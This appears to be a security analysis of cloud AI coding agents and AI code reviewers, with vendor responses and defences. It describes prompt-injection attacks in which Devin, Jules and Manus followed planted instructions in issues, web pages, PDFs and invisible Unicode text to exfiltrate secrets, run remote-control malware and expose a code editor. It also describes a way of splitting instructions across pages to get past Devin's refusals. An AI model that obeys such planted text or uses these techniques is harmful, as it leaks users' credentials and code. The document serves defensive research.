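| Ways out | Terminal, browser, images, published website | Page-reading tool, images, terminal | Browser, images, published code editor |
| Human approval | None | A plan that the system approved after a delay | None |
| Other customers' data | None shown | None shown | None shown |

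### Secrets in Devin's environment variables

A developer can give Devin a task through its website or Slack. Devin works on its own remote machine, with a terminal and a web browser. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access to Devin and tested it in April 2025.

Customers could save passwords and API keys in Devin's settings. According to an older documentation page, Cognition's *Session-Specific Secrets*, a program could then read a secret "like a normal ENV variable". A test that needed a database password could therefore run, but a single command could also list every saved secret, including those the task didn't need. Devin's secrets stayed available while it read strangers' web pages, whereas OpenAI removes Codex's secrets before the agent phase.

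Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes the first attack. Rehberger posted a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool on another website, then asked Devin to investigate the issue. Devin opened the website, followed its instructions and downloaded a program that would give Rehberger remote control. The program failed to run because the file lacked execute permission, so Devin added the permission and tried again. This gave Rehberger a command line on Devin's machine without anyone having approved any of the steps.

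In earlier attempts, Devin had stopped the program soon after starting it, so Rehberger set up his server to send commands as soon as the program connected. He says this could extract secrets within milliseconds. A developer watching the session would have had no time to intervene.

An attacker could steal Devin's secrets without malware. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes an issue about a supposed software error that contained instructions for Devin to send its environment variables to Rehberger's server from the terminal. Devin got the request wrong several times, then corrected it and sent the variables.

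Devin also leaked secrets through its browser. Following instructions in an issue, it added the secrets to a web address on Rehberger's server and opened that address, much as ChatGPT's browsing tool had done in Piltch's test. Devin wrote a short program to encode the data correctly. In a variation, it pasted Jira and Slack tokens into a third party's website.

The third route was through images. Devin's replies could display an image from any website, and loading an image sends its full address to the server that hosts it. A hostile page got Devin to add environment variables to an image address, so displaying the reply sent them to that server. A firewall around Devin's machine may not stop this, because the user's browser normally loads the image. The usual fix is a rule in the chat page that allows images only from approved sites.

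Slack link previews can also leak data, because Slack fetches the linked page and sends any data in the link's address without a click. Rehberger had Devin post such a link with the secret in invisible characters, but no preview appeared and nothing leaked until he clicked the link himself. He concluded that Cognition must have turned off previews for Devin's messages.

Rehberger doesn't give success rates for these tests. Devin sometimes refused requests that named a secret outright, but less explicit wording got through.

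### A preview tool that published Devin's files

A website that Devin is building is normally visible only on Devin's own machine. Devin had a tool that gave such a site a public address so the developer could try it. The tool exposed to the internet a port, which is a numbered channel on which a program accepts connections. Any program could be listening on that port, including one that served private files.

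Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes how Rehberger used this. Devin refused when his instructions asked for everything at once, so he split them between two web pages. The first page told Devin to start a small web server that offered its files, then open the second page. There, he instructed it to make the server public and leak the new address through an image. Rehberger could then browse the files from his own computer.

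Devin may have carried out the attack because each stage resembles ordinary web development. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, slides for a December 2025 talk, Rehberger (2025) writes that Devin often refused the single-stage version but that the two-stage version "works consistently".

Devin published the files without asking for approval, and Rehberger saw no restriction on who could visit the address. He recommended an approval step outside the conversation. Confirmation in the chat is weaker protection because hostile text can make the model skip it. Separate software that pauses the tool until a person agrees would work even if the model followed the attacker's instructions.

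### Cognition's response and later controls

Rehberger reported all three sets of findings on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged them a few days later but did not answer his questions about fixes. He waited more than 120 days before publishing on 6, 7 and 8 August. Cognition has not publicly said whether or when it fixed each flaw.

According to *Giving Devin Credentials*, part of Cognition's current documentation, Devin now gives each secret only to the commands and tools that need it, so secrets are no longer present in every shell. A downloaded program that lists its environment variables should therefore find fewer secrets, or none.

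But Devin still appears to decide which commands need a secret, so an attacker might use a hostile page to persuade it that a malicious command needs one. Customers can require a person's approval before each use of a secret, which would give them a chance to notice the attack, but this setting is off by default. A secret saved for the whole organisation is also available in every member's sessions, so a colleague's careless task could expose it.

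Cognition also offers network restrictions. Its *Security profiles* describes an allowlist that an administrator can set for a session, covering terminal commands, browsing and package installations. A mandatory profile prevents individual teams from loosening the list. Devin can ask for access to a site that is not on it. Customers have to set this up, because a session without a profile has unrestricted network access.

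These controls address the direct connections in Rehberger's tests, but neither page mentions images in the chat or the tool for publishing websites. Cognition does not date the pages, and nobody has published a repeat of the tests under the new settings.

### Jules sent files before proposing a plan

Google opened Jules to the public on 19 May 2025, and Rehberger tested it that month. Jules had a main agent that read the task and proposed a plan, and worker agents that carried out the plan once the user approved it, using more powerful tools, including a terminal. Rehberger thought this was good design because a user could notice a strange website or command before anything happened.

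However, the main agent could already read files and load web pages, and an attacker needs little else to steal data. In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*, Rehberger planted instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Jules to look at it. Jules read a source code file, added its contents to a URL on his server and loaded that URL with its page-reading tool. This sent the whole file to his server before Jules proposed a plan.

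He also had Jules visit a web page that instructed it to display an image. Jules put information from earlier in the conversation into the image's address, which sent the information to his server. While writing the post, he realised that this attack must also have been able to finish before the user approved anything.

Even when Jules proposed a plan, the system approved it automatically if the user did nothing for 20 or 30 seconds (Rehberger's posts differ on the figure). Google later extended this to two minutes. Jules proposed a plan only at the start of a session, so if the user added a task later in the same conversation, Jules began using its tools straight away.

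Rehberger suggested that the plan list every outside site Jules would contact, and that Google block all others. This would make approval more useful, but Google would have to enforce the block on the main agent too, since the theft happened while that agent was still planning.

### Remote control through Jules's open connection

Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* covers Jules's worker agents, whose terminal had unrestricted internet access. Rehberger planted an issue with instructions for Jules to download and run a program. Jules included the malicious steps in its plan, and a worker carried them out after the waiting period. The program connected to Rehberger's server, giving him remote control of Jules's machine.

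A user who read the plan in time could have stopped this attack, but not the earlier leaks. But once the program was running, a refusal by Jules would not have stopped the attack.

If Google had restricted only the page-reading tool, an attacker could still have used the machine's open internet connection to send files from the terminal. An allowlist for the whole machine would have blocked both the download from an unknown site and the connection back to the attacker.

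### Instructions a person could not see

Unicode, the standard that gives each written character a number, includes a set of "tag" characters that match ordinary letters and punctuation. Most software doesn't display them. A language model receives the characters' codes rather than a picture of the page, so it can read a message that a person cannot see.

Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how Rehberger posted an issue that seemed to ask only for a comment in a program. Hidden text in the issue also told Jules to add a function, then compile and test the result, and Jules did so. The function only printed a message, but an attacker could have asked for a backdoor. The model did not always follow hidden text, and Rehberger does not report how often it did.

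A new feature made the trick easier to use. From 26 June 2025, a developer could start a task by adding the label "jules" to an issue, according to Google's *Changelog* (2025). When Rehberger tried this on 15 August, Jules copied the issue's text, including the invisible part. A developer would have seen nothing unusual on GitHub or in Jules's copy of the issue. The extra function appeared in the plan, but only a user who opened the steps would have seen the details.

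Google could remove these characters before the text reaches the model. They have few legitimate uses apart from some flag emoji, which a bug report doesn't need. The makers of Amp Code, another coding agent, had fixed the same problem by the time Rehberger wrote about it that month, according to Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*.

### Google's response and the end of Jules

Google had known about the hidden text the longest. Rehberger reported on 22 February 2024 that its models could read such characters, and Google accepted this as a valid bug. Its models were less capable then, but he found that Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, frequently followed the hidden instructions.

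He reported the Jules findings separately:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Rehberger reports the leaks through images and the page-reading tool |
| 26 May | He reports that Jules follows hidden text |
| 1 June | He reports the remote-control attack |
| 13 June | Google closes the remote-control report, saying its team is already tracking the problem |
| 6 August | Google takes Jules out of beta |
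| 13–15 August | Rehberger publishes |

Google asked to see the posts before publication, and Rehberger sent them the week before. When the posts appeared, he had heard nothing about fixes, and as far as he could tell, Google had not fully dealt with the leaks or the hidden text. In December he still listed the hidden text as unaddressed in Google's models and the API.

On 1 October Google gave Jules a feature that would have made these attacks more valuable. Google's *Use Environment Variables In Jules* (2025) explains that developers could now store settings for each repository and choose whether to make them available for a task. If they did, Jules had access to the settings for the whole task, and the developer could not change that choice after the task started. The per-task choice is a sensible limit, but a developer who stored an API key this way would have left it within Jules's reach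 while it read outside material. No public test shows whether the earlier methods of getting data out still worked by then.

Google may not fix Jules now that it is closing the service. Hale's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (2026) reported on 2 November that Jules was closing after less than two years. 凤凰网's *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026) reproduces the Jules team's closing statement, which describes plans to bring Jules's remote background work into Antigravity, Google's newer coding platform. Users may have another year with Jules. 24 Канал's *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску* gives 11 November 2027 as the date when it becomes read-only, but other reports of the closure do not confirm this date.

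Moving to Antigravity does not alone solve the problem. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes a similar leak through the IDE's own tool for reading web pages.

### Manus published its own code editor

Manus takes on general tasks, such as research and summarising documents, but its machine also included VS Code Server, a version of Microsoft's code editor opened in a web browser. Anyone who logs in to it can read and change the machine's files.

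A closed port and a password kept outsiders away from the editor. Manus could expose the port to the internet itself, using a publishing tool much like Devin's, and it could read the password in a settings file.

In Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, Rehberger put a short set of instructions at the end of a PDF. They took effect when Manus summarised the document:

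1. Manus published the editor's port and received a public address.
2. It read the password from the settings file.
3. It opened a page on Rehberger's server, with the editor's address and password included in the page's address.
4. Rehberger used both to log in.

Manus never asked for approval. The hidden instructions were in a single document, so Rehberger did not need the two-page approach he had used with Devin. In a separate test, Manus leaked a user's first message through an image. Rehberger writes that the editor gave him full control of the "host", by which he means Manus's own machine. He does not report reaching the computer it runs on or another user's session.

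He considers a list of permitted visitors the most obvious practical defence. The editor would then reject a connection from the attacker's computer even with the correct password. Butterfly Effect could also have excluded the editor from the publishing tool, since users don't need to publish the editor to preview a website.

Rehberger reported the findings on 1 June 2025 through Manus's support email, the only channel he could find. The Manus team replied, and they exchanged further messages. When he published in late August, he was still unsure whether the team had committed to a particular fix.

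### One secret and two websites

A coding agent may need internet access to install packages, read documentation newer than its model's training data, and test programs that depend on outside services. Developers can rarely list every useful page in advance. Cognition strongly recommends internet access for Devin's workspace so that everything works. Google added web search to Jules in August 2025 so that it could find current documentation and code examples.

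The argument against open internet access is that the agent may read an attacker's text while it holds something worth stealing. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Devin, Jules and Manus had all three by default, although some of their tasks needed only one or two.

Suppose a courier changes its API for delivery quotes, and an online shop wants an agent to update the code that requests them. The agent has to read the courier's documentation on one website and try the new code against the courier's test server on another, which requires an API key. The shop has already installed the packages the project needs.

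With open access, the agent can finish without interrupting anyone. It reads the documentation, follows a link to a programmer's blog for an example, and runs a test. If the blog contains hidden instructions, the agent may follow them and send the key to the blog's owner. The shop would still get working code, so it might never notice the theft.

An allowlist with only the two courier sites would let the agent do the same job without access to the blog. If the official documentation were incomplete, the agent would have to ask for access to another site, and the shop would lose some time. That delay seems acceptable to protect a key, but less so if the agent has to ask twenty times a day and the developer starts approving every request. Cognition lets a person grant access to a site missing from the list for one session, so the exception need not become permanent.

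The allowlist leaves some risks in this example. If the documentation site accepts public comments, the agent could post the key there, just as Claude's sandbox could upload files through a permitted address. The chat page might still load an image from the attacker's server. A published port is also a risk because it lets visitors in, and the allowlist only controls outgoing connections. The shop would also need to restrict images and require approval for publishing.

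The shop could also avoid giving the agent all three parts of Willison's combination at once. The agent could first read the documentation, which does not require the key, and then run the test in a fresh environment that holds the key and can contact only the test server. Hostile text from the first step might still influence the test program, but the program could send the key only to the courier, which already has it. This takes more setup, and the agent would have to switch back and forth if the test failed and it needed to read more.

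A simpler precaution is to use a key that works only on the test server and cannot book real deliveries, so a thief could do little harm with it. Rehberger advised Cognition to warn customers that any secret on Devin's machine could leak. A shop that took this seriously would use a test-only key even with an allowlist in place.

Open internet access is easier to justify for a public project with no saved secrets, where the agent has little to leak, but it is a poor default for a product that invites customers to store passwords and connect private code. Even blocking all network access would not have stopped Jules from adding the hidden function, because the attacker's instructions arrived in the task and the function went into the code. The developer would still have to find it before merging the change.

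## CodeRabbit: secrets in one process that reached every customer's code

In January 2025 Nils Amiet, a researcher at the security company Kudelski Security, used a free trial account to obtain a key that worked for every GitHub customer of CodeRabbit, a service that uses AI to review proposed code changes. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes the attack. Amiet worked entirely from his own repository, and the other customers didn't have to do anything. The earlier attacks on Devin, Jules and Manus each exposed one user, whose agent had to read planted text first.

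### A code checker that ran customers' programs

When a developer opens a pull request, CodeRabbit analyses the change with language models and posts its review as a comment. It can also run dozens of conventional tools that check code for mistakes and poor style, such as RuboCop, which checks Ruby code.

RuboCop lets a team add its own rules, written as a Ruby program. The team puts the program's location in a settings file, and RuboCop loads the program when it checks the code. This is reasonable on the team's own computers, where the team chose the code being run. But CodeRabbit ran RuboCop on its servers with whatever settings file it found in the customer's repository, so a customer could make CodeRabbit's server run any Ruby program.

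According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company's standard practice was to run its services in sandboxes, but it had deployed RuboCop outside them by mistake. A later audit found no other service running outside a sandbox. The company does not explain how the mistake happened or how long RuboCop had run without a sandbox.

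Amiet opened a pull request in a private repository he owned. It contained a settings file, a short program and enough other Ruby code for CodeRabbit to run the checker. The program collected the environment variables of the process it ran in and sent them to his server, and no network restriction stopped it.

CodeRabbit's AI review posted a comment warning that the program was a critical security risk, while CodeRabbit's server was running it. The warning could not stop this because CodeRabbit decided whether to run RuboCop based on its settings, the file types in the pull request and the size of the change, without waiting for the AI review's result.

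### The secrets RuboCop inherited

CodeRabbit's review service kept its passwords and keys in environment variables. RuboCop inherited those variables, so Amiet's program could read them. Package installers can inherit secrets the same way in Codex's setup phase.

They included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the address and password of CodeRabbit's database, an encryption password, and credentials for GitLab and Jira. The review service had uses for these, but RuboCop didn't need any of them to check a Ruby file.

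The most valuable secret was the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. Customers install a GitHub app on their accounts and give it access to some or all of their repositories. To work on a customer's code, the app needs an installation access token, the same type that BeyondTrust obtained through Codex's code reviews. To get one, it sends GitHub a request that identifies the customer's installation and is signed with the private key. GitHub checks the signature and returns the token.

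| | Installation access token | App's private key |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One installation's repositories, or a chosen few of them | A new token for any installation of the app |
| Lifetime | One hour | Until the app's owner revokes it |

The lifetimes come from GitHub's documentation. Amiet says a token lasts ten minutes, but in his test program ten minutes is the limit on the signed request.

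Each of these tokens would give a thief access to one customer for an hour, but the private key would let the thief keep making them for every customer. GitHub calls the private key an app's "single most valuable secret". BeyondTrust's attack on Codex yielded tokens limited to one user or installation, so an attacker would have had to repeat it for each victim.

### How many repositories, and what a thief could change

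The report's title gives a figure of one million repositories, which Amiet took from CodeRabbit's website. He notes that this total probably includes repositories on GitLab and on customers' own servers, which the GitHub key would not open. The GitHub app had more than 80,000 installations when he wrote, each covering at least one repository and possibly hundreds. The key could therefore open more than 80,000 repositories, but probably fewer than a million.

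CodeRabbit had permission to read and change code in repositories, including private ones. An attacker could have copied a company's unpublished software or added a backdoor to it. They could also have replaced a popular project's download files with malware, which users would have downloaded from the project's genuine page.

CodeRabbit's app did not have permission to edit GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that test and publish a project's code. This limit was useful because workflows often have access to other secrets. But Amiet warns that an attacker who can change the rest of a repository may still be able to exploit a badly written workflow.

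A code-review app needs permission to read code and post comments. If CodeRabbit's app had been limited to those permissions, the stolen key would still have exposed private code, but nobody could have used it to push malware into customers' software. This is why GitHub advises developers to request only the permissions an app needs.

### What the researchers did not do

Amiet's team listed a few folders on CodeRabbit's server and read a couple of files. They found the finished application but could not quickly find its source code, and they stopped because they didn't want to disrupt a service that customers were using. Amiet does not report trying to log in to the database with the stolen password.

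They tested the private key on only a couple of installations, partly because querying all of them might have used up CodeRabbit's GitHub request allowance. CodeRabbit reviews its own code with its product, so the key also let Amiet list the company's private repositories. He explains how an attacker could have copied them but does not report copying any.

So nobody demonstrated a change to a customer's code. Making one would have taken only a small further step, because the key worked and GitHub publishes the permissions that come with it.

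### CodeRabbit's response

Amiet reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit says it disabled RuboCop within one hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three and had RuboCop running inside the sandbox within twelve. It confirmed the fix to Amiet on 30 January. Amiet and CodeRabbit both published accounts in August, after Amiet presented the research at the Black Hat security conference.

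Replacing the credentials was as important as moving RuboCop. The private key did not expire, so anyone who had copied it could have kept using it after CodeRabbit fixed the flaw.

CodeRabbit also added automatic checks that block any service from being deployed outside the sandbox, and it updated its security training. The checks address the actual mistake better than training does.

CodeRabbit wrote in the subtitle of its statement that no customer data was accessed, but in the text it reported only that an investigation found no evidence of access. The second claim is easier to defend, because CodeRabbit does not describe which records it checked, and Amiet's test of the key could have returned the names of customers' repositories even though he took no code.

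### Tenant isolation without an escape

Suppose a hobbyist and a bank both use CodeRabbit. The hobbyist has no account at the bank and cannot open a pull request there. By submitting a program to his own repository, he could have obtained the private key, used it to request a token for the bank's installation, and copied the bank's code without accessing the bank's servers or any container handling its code.

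The process in which CodeRabbit ran Amiet's program already contained a credential for the whole service, so he did not need to leave it. Lahav, by contrast, took over the host beneath Microsoft 365 Copilot's sandbox and found no other customer there.

The sandbox has to separate the customer's program from the service's credentials. Even if CodeRabbit had run its review service in a microVM and deleted the microVM after every pull request, the key would still have been inside with the customer's program.

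One way to do this is to split the work between a trusted program and a sandbox. The trusted program requests a token for the repository under review, downloads the code, and passes only the files to the sandbox. RuboCop checks them there and returns a list of warnings, and the trusted program then posts the review. A malicious extension can still run in the sandbox, but it can read only the code its author submitted.

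Amiet recommends a similar separation. He thinks it is hopeless to stop dozens of checkers from ever running a customer's code, since any update might add another way to do it. He would assume that they can run it, withhold all environment variables from them, and restrict their network access.

The private key could also be kept out of the trusted program's memory. GitHub suggests a key vault, a service that signs requests without revealing the key. An attacker who took over the program might still get requests signed while they controlled it, but could not copy the key and use it later.

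### The same pattern at Qodo, twice

Amiet had earlier found similar flaws in Qodo Merge, another AI code reviewer, whose open-source version could leak a GitHub token for the repository it was reviewing. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes his examination of the hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro, which had more than 15,000 installations and permission to change its users' code.

Customers could again supply a settings file. The software library that read it recognized certain special values, one of which inserted the server's environment variables into a setting. Amiet then posted a pull request comment asking Qodo Merge Pro to display its settings. Qodo had programmed it to leave out anything with a name like "token" or "key", but the setting that now held the secrets had no such name, so the reply included them.

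This attack would have worked even if the server could have reached only GitHub, because CodeRabbit has to post review comments there and the secrets left the server in one of those comments. Carta and Gardner had similarly copied Gemini's program file out through printed output.

One of the secrets was an AWS key with administrator rights. Amiet reported the flaw in April 2025, and Qodo fixed it the next day by turning off the special values. In September he found that a settings file could still make the server load a Python program. He placed his program on the server briefly through a feature that answers questions about documentation, and the server ran it on his second attempt. The program returned the same AWS key, which Qodo had not replaced since April.

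Qodo told Amiet that the key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. Amiet replied with a list of resources in the account, some with "prod" in their names, and Qodo answered that these were misnamed. Even if they were, the key was in the production server's environment, so development and production were less separate than Qodo's answer implied.

Amiet had also run his own program on the production server, which makes the dispute less important. He argues that this alone could have given an attacker access to customers' repositories, though he does not report opening any. Qodo had fixed the flaws by October and replaced the key. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure*, an undated statement that appears to concern this case, acknowledges that a researcher reached sensitive credentials and reports no indication of malicious use.

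Other companies may have had similar problems. When Amiet published the CodeRabbit report, he wrote that some vendors he had contacted never replied and that their products were still vulnerable. He did not name them.

### Other exposures across customers

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable leak of a service-wide credential from Codex, Devin or Jules. The closest finding at OpenAI involved the shared package mirror in ChatGPT, and exploiting it required the victim's session to take part.

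A closer match to CodeRabbit is Smithery, which hosts small programs that connect AI applications to outside tools. Customers supplied the code for each program and a setting that named the folder to package, but Smithery did not check that the folder was inside the customer's repository. In research published in October 2025, GitGuardian, a security company, set this to the folder above the repository and received files from Smithery's build machine, including a token.

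Smithery used this token to store packaged software with its hosting provider, but the token also controlled the machines that ran it. GitGuardian could list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted for customers, and run commands on them. It recorded incoming traffic on one machine and found an API key that a user had sent. A token limited to storing software would have prevented this, even with the folder check missing. Smithery replaced the token the day after the report and finished its fix the day after that.

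A simpler mistake in access rules can also expose customers' data to each other. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) reports that, for about eleven weeks, any logged-in user with the link to a public project on its AI app-building service could read the project's source code and its owner's conversations with the AI. Private projects were unaffected. Nobody needed a stolen credential or a program running in a sandbox to see this data, so stronger sandboxes would not have prevented the exposure.

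GitHub itself had a more serious flaw in 2026. Wiz's *Securing GitHub* reports that any logged-in user could run commands on GitHub's servers by uploading code in a particular way. Some of these servers stored data for multiple customers, and SecurityWeek quotes Wiz's finding that they held millions of other users' public and private repositories. Most of the agents described here fetch code from GitHub, so a flaw there can expose a repository even if the agent's provider handles tokens carefully.

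Codex was involved in a breach that September, although its isolation did not fail. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that the security startup Hacktron used a bug in OpenAI's community forum as the starting point for taking over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected Codex to the repository that holds OpenAI's internal code. Hacktron used that connection to open a harmless pull request and stopped without reading the source code. Codex gave the intruders the access the employee had authorised, so the useful defences were to secure accounts better and connect Codex to fewer repositories.

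## How providers now restrict cloud coding environments

BeyondTrust could steal GitHub tokens from Codex because the tokens were in the same container as code that an attacker controlled. To guard against this kind of theft, some companies that run cloud coding agents now keep credentials outside the agent's machine or remove them before the model starts work, and most can limit which addresses the machine can contact. Outsiders have tested only a few of these controls, and nearly all public information about them comes from the companies' own documentation.

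### Default settings

The table lists each service's default network access, where it stores secrets, and the date each description was current. Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's coding agent. Cursor, best known for its AI code editor, also has cloud agents that do similar work on remote machines.

| Service | Network during setup | Network while the agent works | Saved secrets | Stated isolation | What persists |
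|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web, November 2026 | Allowlist | Allowlist | Outside the machine; a proxy adds them to requests | Virtual machine | Setup snapshot, about seven days |
| Copilot cloud agent, April–August 2026 | Outside the firewall | Allowlist for terminal commands | Readable by the agent | Temporary environment; type not stated | Not stated |
| Codex, April–May 2026 | Open | Off | Removed before the agent starts | Container | Prepared container, up to 12 hours |
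| Cursor cloud agents, April 2026 | Not stated separately | Open | Encrypted in storage; optionally hidden from the model | Virtual machine | Code on disk while the agent is accessible |
| Devin, undated | Not checked | Open | Given to the commands that need them | Not checked | Not checked |
| Jules, 2025 | Not checked | Open | Readable by the agent if enabled for the task | Not checked | Not checked |

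OpenAI and Anthropic treat setup scripts in almost opposite ways. In Codex, the setup script has the saved secrets and open internet access, and by default the agent has neither. In Claude Code, the setup script can contact only the addresses that the agent can. Anthropic also runs the script before loading the session's environment variables, and its proxy does not add secrets to the script's requests.

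A tampered package could therefore steal less during Claude Code's setup and would have fewer places to send what it stole. But if the setup needs a password, such as one for a private package registry, the developer may have to write it into the setup script, which anyone who uses the environment can read.

The entries in the isolation column are also uncertain. Anthropic says each session gets a fresh virtual machine, but a blogger who writes as oikon48 inspected the service in early 2026 and found a container running under gVisor. Both could be right, because gVisor can run inside a virtual machine. Anthropic may also have changed the design since. The blogger counted 16 processor cores, whereas Anthropic promises four in its November guide.

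### How Claude Code keeps the GitHub token outside

Suppose the developer with the date bug gives the job to Claude Code. Her GitHub token gives access to both the date app and her company's payment software. Anthropic keeps the token encrypted on its own servers and never puts it in the virtual machine.

1. Anthropic starts the machine and gives its Git program a limited credential.
2. When Claude pushes its fix, Git sends the request to a proxy outside the machine, with the limited credential attached.
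3. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the operation. It rejects an attempt to delete a branch, for example.
4. If the request passes, the proxy replaces the limited credential with the developer's token and forwards the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub carries out the push, and the token stays outside the machine throughout.

Programs that call GitHub's API go through the same proxy. Many of them read a token from an environment variable, so Anthropic puts a placeholder there and the proxy substitutes the real token later. The proxy answers API requests only for repositories the developer has attached to the session and returns an error for any others.

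The proxy also blocks requests in GraphQL, a query language that lets a program get many kinds of data from GitHub through one address. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but these requests are probably harder to check because the address alone doesn't identify the repository. This block causes some standard GitHub commands for pull requests and issues to fail.

This design would have made BeyondTrust's attack on Codex much less useful. If Anthropic had made OpenAI's mistake, a malicious branch name might still run a command, but the command could read only the limited credential and the placeholder. The contractor in the earlier example could not have used either to open the payment software. Anthropic does not say whether the limited credential works from another computer, so he might have been able to use it against the date app, which he could already read.

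A developer can undo this protection by saving her own GitHub token as an environment variable. Anthropic passes the token into the machine unchanged, and any command can read it.

*What I learned from using Claude Code on the web*, a post from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a test in which the writer limited Anthropic's GitHub app to four repositories but could still start sessions on others. He chose the extra repositories himself, so he had not broken through the proxy. But a manager could easily assume that leaving a repository off the app's list blocks access to it. The writer concluded that a company has to restrict which repositories its staff can use through each person's GitHub permissions.

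### Keys for other services

In July 2026 Claude Code had no safe place for other credentials, and Anthropic told customers not to store API keys in a cloud environment because any command could read its variables. By late November Anthropic had added network secrets, which work like the GitHub proxy. The customer saves a key and lists the hosts it is for. When a request to one of those hosts leaves the machine, the proxy adds the key.

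The online shop that wanted an agent to update its delivery quotes could use this for the courier's API key. Claude writes the new code and runs it against the courier's server. The request Claude sends doesn't contain the key, but the server responds as though it did. If Claude reads a programmer's blog with hidden instructions to send the key to a stranger, it can't do so because it doesn't have the key.

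A proxy lets a program use a key for the whole session. To allow this in Codex, the developer would have to store the key as an ordinary variable, which the agent can read. Even with a proxy, a key that a program needs for its own calculations, such as decrypting a file, has to be inside the machine.

For its Agents API, OpenAI recommends a similar proxy called a credential broker, which adds secrets to approved requests outside the environment. For sandboxes it hosts, OpenAI offers a vault that keeps the secrets' real values outside the sandbox. Its spring 2026 guide to Codex still describes removing secrets after setup.

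Customers could miss that listing a host for a network secret also lets the session contact that host, even if the environment's allowlist would otherwise block it. A customer can also use one wildcard to list all of a domain's subdomains. If the service at that domain lets users create subdomains, an attacker could create one and have the agent send it a request, and the proxy might then deliver the secret to the attacker. Listing the exact host instead of a wildcard avoids this risk.

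### What an agent can do without stealing a key

A proxy keeps a key secret but still lets the agent use it. Anthropic describes matching requests by host, so the proxy would presumably add a courier company's key to a request to book a thousand deliveries as well as to a request for a quote. Hidden instructions could lead the agent to send either request, so a test-only key is still the better choice.

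The same applies to GitHub. Claude Code can post comments, so if a session had both a private and a public repository attached, hidden instructions might get Claude to paste private code into a public discussion. The proxy would not block this, because reading the private repository and commenting on the public one are both permitted.

Hostile text could also make the agent write a backdoor, as it made Jules write an unwanted function. The agent's push permissions determine where that code can go. In July, Anthropic's proxy accepted pushes only to the session's current working branch. By late November, Anthropic's guide said the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update" but does reject deletions and tags (labels that often mark a release).

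Anthropic gives no reason for the change and refers customers to GitHub's branch protection rules, which can require a review before anyone changes the main branch. Without such rules, a manipulated session could now put code straight into the main branch if the user has permission to do so.

According to GitHub, its Copilot agent can push to only one branch, cannot run Git's push command directly, and cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The person who asked for the change cannot approve it either. GitHub also holds back a project's automated workflows until someone with write access has reviewed the code, which keeps unreviewed code away from the workflows' secrets. Customers can turn off this review requirement.

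GitHub restricts what reaches Copilot as well. Only people with write access can start the agent, and GitHub never passes it comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as notes that a web page does not display. Google had not done this for Jules. GitHub's rule about outsiders covers comments, so a bug report from an outsider may still reach the agent when a developer assigns the report to it.

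### GitHub's firewall for Copilot

GitHub turns on a firewall for Copilot by default to reduce the risk that a mistake or a hostile instruction will leak code. The firewall always permits the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub. A recommended allowlist, also on by default, adds package registries for twelve programming languages, along with sites for operating-system packages, containers and test browsers.

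When the firewall blocks a connection, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to contact it. This gives a developer more information than a failed test would. For example, if Copilot was asked to change a date format and ran a command that tried to contact an unfamiliar server, the developer would have good reason to reread the issue.

GitHub acknowledges that the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its terminal tool, inside its environment on GitHub Actions, the company's system for running automated jobs. The firewall does not cover setup steps or MCP servers, which are programs that connect an AI system to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol standard. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall, and that customers should not treat it as "a comprehensive security solution".

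The exemption for setup matters because of where Copilot's secrets are stored. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* describes a store called Agents, separate from the secrets for a repository's automated workflows. Copilot cannot read the workflow secrets, so it cannot access a key for publishing releases kept there unless someone copies the key into Agents. By contrast, CodeRabbit's code checker inherited every secret held by the service running it.

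But Copilot can read what is in the Agents store. GitHub supplies those secrets as environment variables to the setup steps and the agent's commands. A malicious package installed during setup could therefore read the secrets and send them out over an unrestricted network, as in Codex. Unlike Codex, Copilot keeps the secrets available while the agent works, when the firewall is the main obstacle to sending them out. GitHub masks their values in session logs, which helps if the agent prints one by accident.

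Secrets whose names start with a certain prefix go only to MCP servers, and the agent's commands cannot read them. However, the firewall does not cover those servers. If a server can send messages or fetch any web page, an agent that follows hidden instructions could use it to leak data. A server that only looks up entries in a company's bug tracker would be much less useful to an attacker.

In 2026 GitHub gave companies more control over these settings. In April, it announced that administrators could turn on the firewall for every repository at once and stop individual repositories from adding addresses (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*). By default, firewall settings are still managed separately for each repository. *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* describes sharing a secret across all or selected repositories, which is convenient but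 gives more sessions access to the same key.

In May, GitHub added a REST API for reading each repository's firewall, tool and workflow settings, so a company with a thousand repositories could find those where someone had switched the firewall off (*Audit repository Copilot cloud agent configuration via the REST API*, 2026). In July, GitHub (2026) let customers write separate setup steps for Copilot's code reviews. Without them, a review uses the coding agent's steps, so a company that checks only one of the two products could overlook what the other runs.

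### Cursor's open default

Cursor gives its cloud agents open internet access and lets them run every terminal command without approval. Cursor acknowledges in *Security & Network* that an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent upload code to a malicious website. Customers can instead limit agents to a default list of domains plus their own additions, or to only the domains they list themselves. Even under the strictest setting, agents can contact code-hosting providers and Cursor's own services.

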